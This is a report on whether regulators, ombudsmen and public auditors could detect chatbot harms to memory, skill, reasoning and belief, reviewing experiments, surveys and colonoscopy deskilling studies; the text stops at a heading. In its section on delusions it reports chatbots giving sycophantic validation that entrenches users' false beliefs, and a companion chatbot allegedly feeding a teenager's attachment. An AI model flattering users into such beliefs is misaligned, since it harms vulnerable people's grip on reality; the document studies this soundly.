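# Regulators, ombudsmen and public auditors of AI, and whether they can detect harm to how people think

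## Harms to thinking and the public bodies that could watch for them

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to look things up, write, make decisions and talk through their troubles. Psychiatrists, teachers and legislators now ask whether some of this use damages people's thinking, including their memory, reasoning, beliefs and skills. Three kinds of public body could help find out. Regulators enforce rules on companies, ombudsmen investigate complaints, and public auditors check the work of government. These bodies were set up for other jobs, such as stopping misleading adverts or tracing wasted budgets, and how well they could detect a change in people's thinking depends a good deal on the kind of change.

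Owen and Ines are two invented chatbot users. Owen runs the night shift at a warehouse. He asks a chatbot about patterns in the delivery codes, and it tells him he has found something significant. Six weeks later, he sleeps three hours a night and believes the codes carry messages for him. His wife calls a doctor. Ines writes briefing notes for a housing charity. In her first year using a chatbot, she has it tidy her drafts. By the third, she gives it the documents and edits what it writes. Her notes are as good as before, and she finishes them sooner. One morning the service is down, and when she tries to write a note herself, she cannot work out which point should come first.

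A *cognitive harm* is a lasting worsening of memory, reasoning, judgement, skill or grip on reality caused by using a technology. Both cases qualify if the worsening lasts and the chatbot caused it, though neither condition is easy to establish. Owen's is an *acute harm*, which appears in one identifiable person within days to months. Ines's would be a *gradual harm*, which is small in each person, develops slowly, and can be seen only by comparing many people or many years. Her bad morning is weak evidence of lasting harm, because she may have been tired, or out of practice in a way that a week's work would fix.

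Owen's case leaves traces such as a date, a doctor's note and a chat log, whereas Ines's leaves only finished work. This difference affects what enters the public record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drawn from three repositories that rely heavily on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. By its own account, slow harms "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". A low count of slow harms in such a database is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

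Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that gradual harms are hard to detect because they are hard to observe, attribute and measure. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow change in a user's confidence leaves no similar record. If a user grows isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. Measuring the change requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average can hide harm to a subgroup. The paper is a position paper that reasons from social media, so it suggests mechanisms to look for but does not estimate how common the harm is.

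The line between acute and gradual harm is also not always clear. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected from people who linked a mental health crisis to a chatbot. Among accounts that gave the length of use, the median was 12 months. A breakdown that looks sudden to hospital staff may have developed over a long time. *Why we turn to AI systems and why cognitive integrity is at stake*, from the European think tank CFG, objects to policy built around psychiatric diagnosis because, by the time a patient meets the criteria, the causes have been at work for months or years.

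### How many people use chatbots

A harm too small to notice in one person matters mainly if it affects many people. *AI Chatbots* (August 2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state legislature, gathers the usual figures on chatbot use. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that around 50% of American adults use chatbots and about 25% use them almost daily. A 2025 Pew survey put use among teenagers at 64%.

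Pew questioned 5,119 people in February and found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, or some 65 million people in an adult population of roughly 270 million. This included 12% who used them several times a day and 4% who used them almost constantly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Daily use was much more common among people aged 30 to 49 (34%) than among those 65 and over (7%), according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows that overall use has grown fast, from about a third of adults in 2024 to about half, although Pew changed the question's wording in between and had put the older question only to people who had heard of chatbots.

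People use chatbots mostly for work and information. In the same survey, 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work, while one adult in ten used them for emotional support. Far more people are therefore in Ines's position than in Owen's, whatever proportion of either group is harmed.

### Offloading that does no harm

Nearly everything people do with a chatbot is *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to a tool. The habit is much older than computers, and it usually helps. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which external reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. Even *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which is about the danger of relying on AI, grants that calculators do little or no damage to adults who already know arithmetic. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes how offloading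 can improve performance while weakening memory, but few people would call it a harm to forget a phone number stored in their phone.

The quantity to watch is *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does a task without the AI. A drop in this performance is a harm only if it lasts and the person still needs the ability or other people rely on it. No test can settle that last condition, because whether Ines needs to be able to structure an argument alone depends on her job and on what she wants to be capable of.

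Some philosophers would deny that Ines has lost anything. On Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" view, a tool that someone reliably has at hand is part of that person's cognitive system, so we should assess Ines together with her chatbot. This view fits a notebook better than a commercial service that can fail, change overnight or be wrong. On the risk of error, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models are not dependable across all the abilities they might displace, so the usual justification for letting a narrow skill lapse doesn't apply. That objection weakens as models improve, but better models would not prevent outages like the one Ines experienced.

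A second argument concerns how much of the task a person hands over. Someone with a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still works out the structure of the problem, which a chatbot can also take over. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) adopts the researchers Shaw and Nave's term *cognitive surrender* for taking the AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. In her first year, Ines offloaded only the polishing and made the argument herself. By her third year she was closer to surrender, though nobody could say exactly when that changed.

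### Four suspected kinds of harm

**Loss of skill.** *Deskilling* means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the task. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe partial atrophy along a spectrum, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) adds that everyday convenience makes the process feel normal. Users sometimes sense it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people who depended on chatbots felt their critical thinking slipping, and that bystanders also saw real-world skills failing to develop. But feelings are a poor gauge, and most people don't report such harm. In Pew's survey, 5% of adults said chatbots hurt their productivity and 11% said chatbots hurt their creativity. An employer sees only the output, which doesn't get worse as long as the tool keeps working.

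People who see work done without AI, such as examiners, are best placed to notice these harms. Hospitals occasionally see such work too. Researchers could look for skill loss among Polish endoscopists because some colonoscopies were still done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews their finding of a decline, which a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not reproduce. Offloading work to AI becomes harmful when people lack the ability on the day they need it. Someone who knowingly gives up mental arithmetic has accepted a trade-off, but a trainee who never learns to read a scan lacks a skill that patients assume she has.

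**Uncritical acceptance of answers.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount whatever contradicts it. Accepting one wrong answer is a mistake, but it does not meet the definition of a cognitive harm. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* distinguishes overreliance, a misjudgement in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement.

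People can notice overreliance on AI only when someone else can check the answer, such as a colleague who reviews the code or a judge who looks up a case and finds that it does not exist. Politics and personal advice offer no such check. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues, on theoretical grounds, that people run a greater risk when they take their beliefs from a chatbot than when they give it an ordinary task such as drafting a reply. It is sensible to trust a source that is usually right, as people do with doctors and timetables, but trust becomes a problem when it no longer varies with how reliable the source is or with what is at stake.

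**False or delusional beliefs** range from a mistaken conviction about a colleague to psychosis. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that distorted pictures of reality came most often from sycophantic validation, in which the chatbot emphatically agrees with what the user already believes, and less often from invented facts. The harm is a belief that persists despite correction, so a person who gets a wrong answer but drops it when corrected has suffered nothing lasting.

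For that reason, the person who holds the belief is often the last to recognise that something is wrong. Of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 95 came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognise their own beliefs as doubtful, was 38 percentage points more common in the second group of accounts. Part of that gap may arise because outsiders write in about the worst cases, and nobody verified any of the reports. Clinicians also notice, if they ask. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 54,000 patients were screened. This kind of search can find only cases in which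 someone recorded one of the search terms.

The company has the most data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's own finding that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with psychosis or mania while using it. The figure doesn't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to those signs.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) defines **dependence** as coming to rely on the system for emotional support, judgement or tasks that users once managed themselves. It overlaps with loss of skill, but a dependent user may still have the skill and be unable to stop using the chatbot. Attachment alone doesn't worsen thinking, so dependence is a cognitive harm only where it replaces or weakens the person's own judgement. Heavy use alone isn't enough either. Li and colleagues mention studies in which AI companions briefly eased loneliness,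 and many people rely heavily on a calendar without harm. The worrying signs are failed attempts to cut down and a shrinking social circle.

Families tend to see those signs first. Users may discover their own dependence when an update changes the chatbot's personality. According to JCOTS, some people have experienced grief and anxiety after such changes. In the best-known case, a 14-year-old boy formed an intense attachment to a companion chatbot on Character.AI over ten months. His mother saw him withdrawing and tried to cut down the time he spent on it. He died by suicide in February 2024. The harm had been visible only inside his household until a lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fed the attachment.

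The first two kinds of harm nearly always develop gradually. Delusions are the typical acute harm. Dependence begins slowly and occasionally ends in an emergency, which is when public bodies tend to hear of it.

### Regulators, ombudsmen and public auditors

A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to make firms follow rules, usually through orders and fines. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC can demand documents and testimony from a company it suspects. It can also issue a *6(b) order*, which requires a company to file a sworn report for a study, even if the FTC hasn't accused it of anything.

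An *ombudsman* is an independent office that investigates complaints and recommends remedies, usually without the power to enforce them. The European Ombudsman takes complaints about poor administration by European Union institutions, which must give the office the information it asks for but may refuse its recommendations. A user harmed by a chatbot could not complain there about the company, but could complain that the European Commission had failed to act on a warning about it.

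A *public audit body* is an independent state auditor that examines government bodies and reports to the legislature. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can sue to get them. It has no general right to private firms' records, so it could examine what the Federal Trade Commission did about chatbots but could not order OpenAI to hand over its logs.

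| | Regulator | Ombudsman | Public audit body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | US Federal Trade Commission | European Ombudsman | US Government Accountability Office |
| Can compel | Documents, testimony and sworn reports from companies; changes in conduct, through orders | Information from EU institutions; no remedies | Records from federal agencies; no changes in conduct |
| Answers to | Congress, for its budget and oversight; the courts, which review its orders; the president appoints its members | The European Parliament, which elects the ombudsman | Congress |
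| Produces | Studies, lawsuits, settlements and orders | Findings on complaints, recommendations, an annual report | Public reports with recommendations to agencies |

Of regulators, ombudsmen and public auditors, only regulators deal with AI companies directly. The other two can find out whether a regulator looked for harms to thinking, and report publicly what they find.

### From information to action

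These bodies will fail to address a cognitive harm unless information about it reaches them, someone infers a cause, and one with a mandate to act does so.

Owen's case produces plenty of information, but it is scattered. The hospital has his notes, the company has the conversation, and his wife may write to a consumer agency. Even if someone puts the pieces together, the cause is still debatable. About a third of the accounts in Morrin and colleagues' collection mention an earlier mental illness, and a doctor who sees one in Owen's file might reasonably stop looking for other causes. A health authority that sees a cluster of such patients may also have no mandate over a software company, and the FTC, which has one, does not see what happens in psychiatric wards.

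In Ines's case, detection fails at the first step because she has nothing to report. Even if a survey picked up a decline among people like her, somebody would have to show that chatbots caused it, rather than a change in the job or in who takes such jobs. Most of the information that might help is privately held. JCOTS lists independent safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting for commercial chatbots as missing. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's scientific panel on AI counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It describes policymakers as having to choose between acting now on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

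Legislators sometimes act on thin evidence. By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed laws on chatbots, most of them concerned with self-harm, delusional thinking and emotional dependence, although JCOTS found little evidence of cause and effect across whole populations. Several widely reported deaths had drawn attention to the subject, and for an acute harm, a few well-documented cases can make up for weak population-level evidence. A slow decline in drafting or reasoning produces no such cases. Detecting it would require repeated tests of how people perform unaided, which none of the three bodies in the table routinely runs.

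## What studies have found about AI use and thinking

Researchers have started to test how people perform without AI after using it, mostly with students and paid volunteers, and often within a single session. How far to trust a result depends on the study's design. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to use AI or not, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the AI. In a field study, people choose how to use a tool, and researchers have to rule out everything else that changed in the meantime. A survey taken at one moment can show that heavy users think less critically, but not whether AI use is the cause.

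### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, but it was removed without warning for the last three. The control group worked alone throughout. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

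The second experiment repeated the first with a better way of selecting participants, and the third used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each took about 15 minutes. The table gives the results for the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI. An *effect size* is a difference between groups measured in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread. It allows comparisons between tests with different scales.

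| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Effect size | Skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% and 1% |

The gap in the first row is probably exaggerated. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test to select people before anyone saw the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.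 Over three questions, that is one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The evidence that people give up more easily is even weaker, because the difference in how often people skipped questions in the second experiment, the largest of the three, could be due to chance.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later got 65% right on their own, against 76% for those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI rather than being assigned at random. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it scored 89%, while the control group, which also worked without AI, scored 77%. Some of the gap in scores therefore probably comes from differences between the people who chose each approach.

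The AI users may also have missed practice rather than lost any ability. By the time of the test, the control group had practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, and much of the AI group had not. Missing that practice is a real harm to a student. Ines, though, could already write a briefing note before she had a chatbot, and the worry is that this ability has faded, which a fifteen-minute session can't test. Liu and colleagues also measured performance immediately after the AI was removed, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

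Two trials in education ran for longer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes the first, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice than the control group but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Romero's *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* (2026), a compilation of more than 30 studies, includes the second, in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored about 58%, compared with about 69% for those who had studied in the traditional way. This is the best sign so far that the harm can outlast a session, but the trial was small and again concerned material that students never properly learned.

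### AI that teaches

Bastani and colleagues also tested a chatbot that guided students' reasoning instead of giving answers. By Romero's account, it raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the drop in exam scores. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, so a public body that waits for complaints could miss this kind of harm.

Other trials in Romero's compilation found learning gains. In a trial with 194 students at Harvard, those who used an AI tutor built to ask questions learned more than twice as much as those in an active-learning class, and in less time. In Nigeria, a six-week programme with Microsoft's Copilot produced gains that the researchers estimated were equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The programme ran after school and teachers guided the work, so the gains can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

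Romero concludes from trials like these that the outcome depends on whether the AI replaces a student's mental work or supports it. The compilation also lists three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three found that ChatGPT improved learning overall, but one of them, covering 69 studies, included no later tests of whether the gains lasted.

These results show that using AI does not always make people worse at thinking. They are less reassuring about everyday use, because the clearest gains came from tools or lessons designed for teaching. An employee with a deadline usually wants the finished document and has little reason to ask a chatbot for hints.

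### Accepting wrong answers

People can also keep a skill but not use it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

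In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, about two-thirds could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, at random and always with an explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, and when the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it about four times in five. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average against 65% for people without the chatbot.

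People with access to the chatbot got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. On these figures, access would have lowered their scores only if the chatbot had been wrong on more than about 64% of the questions. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible. It is worrying, though, that participants discriminated so little between right and wrong answers. Those who consulted the chatbot followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

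Payment and immediate feedback made people more careful in general, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy considerably. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Each person also answered one question without AI, which 64% of the paid group got right, compared with 42% of the unpaid group. Relative to accuracy on that question, wrong advice lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 percentage points and the unpaid group's by about 12. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy fell, but they were no better or worse than the others at telling good advice from bad.

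Another experiment had a similar result. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

None of this shows a lasting change. Shaw and Nave measured overreliance in the moment and did not test whether people reasoned worse after they stopped using the chatbot. The setting was also unusual, since real chatbots aren't wrong half the time on short puzzles. As models improve, deferring to them should cause fewer mistakes on average, though people may also have even less reason to check.

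### Four weeks of conversation

No ethics board would let researchers try to induce delusions, so there is no experiment on what happened to Owen. The evidence on such cases comes from patient records and personal accounts. The nearest thing to a trial concerns emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026), which presents a self-assessment tool for AI users, these participants sent more than 300,000 messages, and those who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

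The trial randomly assigned people to one of three modes of interaction and one of three types of conversation, but it did not assign how much they talked. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation and doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial also can't compare use with no use. According to Romero, a year-long study of more than 2,000 people by Folk and Dunn (2025) found an effect in both directions: loneliness predicted chatbot use, which predicted more loneliness four months later.

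Fang's team, which included OpenAI researchers, did not test participants' judgement or reasoning, so the trial does not show how often dependence amounts to a cognitive harm.

### Students before and after ChatGPT

Experiments are short, and their participants know they are being observed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* instead examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot and have answered in seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to give to a chatbot because students must read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students had just become quicker or less diligent, their work on both kinds of problem should have changed.

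Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth graders, the youngest pupils studied. These figures are based on 3.2 million interactions. On a placement test that uses the same kinds of problem, students who were unsupervised also got faster at word problems after ChatGPT appeared, while supervised students did not. This pattern is hard to explain without AI use.

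The evidence that students know less is much weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. On word problems, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring them down to about 53%. The margin of error is wide, from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, presumably because students were looking the answers up.

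There are several reasons for caution. Nobody observed whether any student used AI. The data on study time and the placement test results came from different datasets, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who copied homework were the ones who later failed questions. The supervised answers go back only to mid-2020, so all those from before ChatGPT date from the pandemic or its aftermath. The researchers found no sign that results on the two kinds of problem were already drifting apart, but with so few answers they could have missed a modest drift. Four of the five authors also work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

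Still, Bastani's trial used a different method and also found that students did better in practice but worse on exams, and the two studies have different weaknesses. Together they are reasonable evidence that some students now learn less mathematics than they would have without chatbots. They don't show how many students this affects, or whether those students catch up later.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

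The evidence on whether people can lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists whose unaided work seemed to decline after their clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* confirms that the widely quoted fall of 6% is a fall of six percentage points. In relative terms, the detection rate dropped by about 21%.

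A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study had no control group of doctors who never used the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists other specialists' published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. It covered only 19 doctors, and it found no significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in the detection of advanced growths. If the doctors had become worse at looking, both figures would probably have dropped too.

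A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was better designed for the question. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

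| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. But the trial doesn't refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a true fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The software hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors had been doing colonoscopies for about 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

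A study's choice of outcome may also affect whether it detects a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier randomised trial in which much of the benefit of such software came from finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors lose the habit of spotting those, a study that counts only larger polyps could miss the change.

One small study also suggests that training with AI may improve doctors' skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists and reported that those who had trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies on their own. With so few people, one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. Nobody yet knows whether this software erodes doctors' skill, even though the field has studied that question more directly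 than almost any other profession has.

### Surveys and a study of brain activity

Newspaper stories about AI and thinking often rest on weaker studies than these. Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with the strongest link among the youngest. Gerlich's analysis suggests that cognitive offloading explains the link. But people who dislike effortful thinking may also use AI more, and measuring everyone only once can't separate the two explanations. Age complicates the comparison further, because younger and older people differ in much more than chatbot use.

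Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task. This finding concerns effort and is weak evidence about ability, because someone who checks less may have become careless or may have learned which answers don't need checking.

Both studies also rely, at least partly, on self-reports, which are unreliable on this subject. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who clearly used AI for their coursework denied it.

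In the most famous study of this kind, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 adults write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, while scalp electrodes recorded how strongly electrical activity in different brain regions was linked. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), the study involved three 20-minute sessions over four months. The ChatGPT group had the weakest links, and Margondai and colleagues report that 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

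Neither result is surprising, because people who let a chatbot write the essay do less mental work and have less reason to remember the wording. That would be a harm only if it carried over to later work without the chatbot, and the evidence that it does is very slight. In a final session, 18 volunteers switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote alone, and their brain activity remained lower, which the researchers took as a sign of "cognitive debt". The others switched in the opposite direction, so the claim rests on only some of the 18. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most" and cite a methodological comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) that documents problems in the analysis and reporting.

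There isn't a large body of better research beyond these studies. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) searched the literature up to August 2025 and gathered 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. The review deliberately looked only for harm, so the number of papers that found it can't be used to judge the balance of good and bad effects.

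### What happened with earlier tools

People had similar worries about earlier technologies, and some of those worries have not held up. A 2011 study by Sparrow and colleagues found that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, but Margondai and colleagues note that parts of the study have repeatedly failed to replicate. Other researchers claimed that having a smartphone nearby impairs memory. Žnidarič and colleagues cite recent analyses in which this effect is often indistinguishable from zero. Calculators did better than their critics expected, improving students' mathematical skills in two meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies.

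The biggest piece of contrary evidence is Benge and Scullin (2025), which combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using devices may keep the mind active, but people whose memory is failing may also give up on computers, and people with more education and money tend both to use more technology and to stay healthier. Gerlich's much smaller survey has the same weakness, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss one correlation for that reason and rely on the other.

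Benge and Scullin's result is evidence mainly against the general idea that handing tasks to machines weakens the mind. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the technology was mostly older and the people had finished their education long before. Not all the older tools look harmless, though. Margondai and colleagues also mention a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

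The disagreement is about whether a chatbot is more like a calculator or is something new because it can also work out the structure of a problem. If people keep their reasoning in practice by working out that structure themselves, the reassuring record of older tools may not apply to chatbots. Margondai and colleagues find this argument plausible but call it a hypothesis with early and limited support.

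### How far the evidence goes

People who let an AI supply the answers while they practise tend to do worse when they have to work without it soon afterwards. Several randomised trials in mathematics and one in reading support this, and the ALEKS records suggest that it also happens outside experiments. The effect seems to be small to moderate and depends on how people use the AI. A well-designed AI tutor can avoid or reverse it.

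It is much less certain whether adults lose skills they already have. The best evidence comes from 32 endoscopists in two countries, and the results conflict. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the early studies do not establish a decline that persists after people stop using AI. None of these studies did what a trial of someone in Ines's position would require. Such a trial would have to record how well she wrote before she had a chatbot, follow her for years, then test her without it and compare her with similar people who had used it less.

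None of these studies has established an effect on a whole population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, alongside effects on the labour market, and warns that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. The six-point gap from an experiment with fractions can't be assumed to apply to the tens of millions of Americans who use chatbots daily, because they use them for different tasks, in different ways, and may keep up their skills elsewhere.

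## Why a change across a whole population is hard to detect

To find out whether chatbots were weakening a population's thinking, a public body would have to compare users with a *comparison group* of similar people who use chatbots less or not at all. The difference would probably be small. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost access to a chatbot scored 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations below people who had never had one. A lasting effect on a population is likely to be smaller, because most people use chatbots for only some of their thinking.

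Small effects need large studies. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect size in SD. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Researchers usually accept 5%, which makes z₁ 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The numerator is then about 15.7. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires 15.7 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 SD requires about 39,000.

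The typical study in the literature that Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed tested around 100 people once. If it split them into two groups of 50, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Researchers usually measure AI use by asking people, who may not remember or may not want to admit it. Even an honest answer can be hard to interpret. Ines would have said she used a chatbot for work every day in both her first year and her third, although she wrote the notes herself in her first year and the chatbot wrote them in her third.

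The largest surveys have the same weakness. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. In PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. But the data on their habits come from questionnaires, as María del Mar Sánchez Vera, a specialist in educational technology, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*.

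Errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that users truly score 0.05 SD below non-users, and that a survey records equal numbers of users and non-users but misclassifies a quarter of each group. Recorded use then has a correlation of 0.5 with true use. Three-quarters of the recorded users are true users, so their group averages 0.0375 SD below true non-users. A quarter of the recorded non-users are also true users, so their group averages 0.0125 SD below true non-users. The difference between the recorded groups is therefore 0.025 SD, half the true effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so the study now needs four times as many people.

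| True effect size | People per group, use recorded perfectly | People per group, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 SD | 78 | 310 |
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 157,000 |

This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to people's scores. If struggling students are the most likely to deny using AI, they lower the average score of the supposed non-users, which hides even more of the harm.

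Researchers can record AI use much better in a small study. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) followed 211 undergraduates through two in-person sessions about a week apart. Supervisors watched the students, and the researchers also had the students' ChatGPT logs and self-reports. Nobody can supervise 12,600 people this closely for years. In this trial, access to AI improved learning, so a population study would need to test for an effect in either direction.

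### No agreed test

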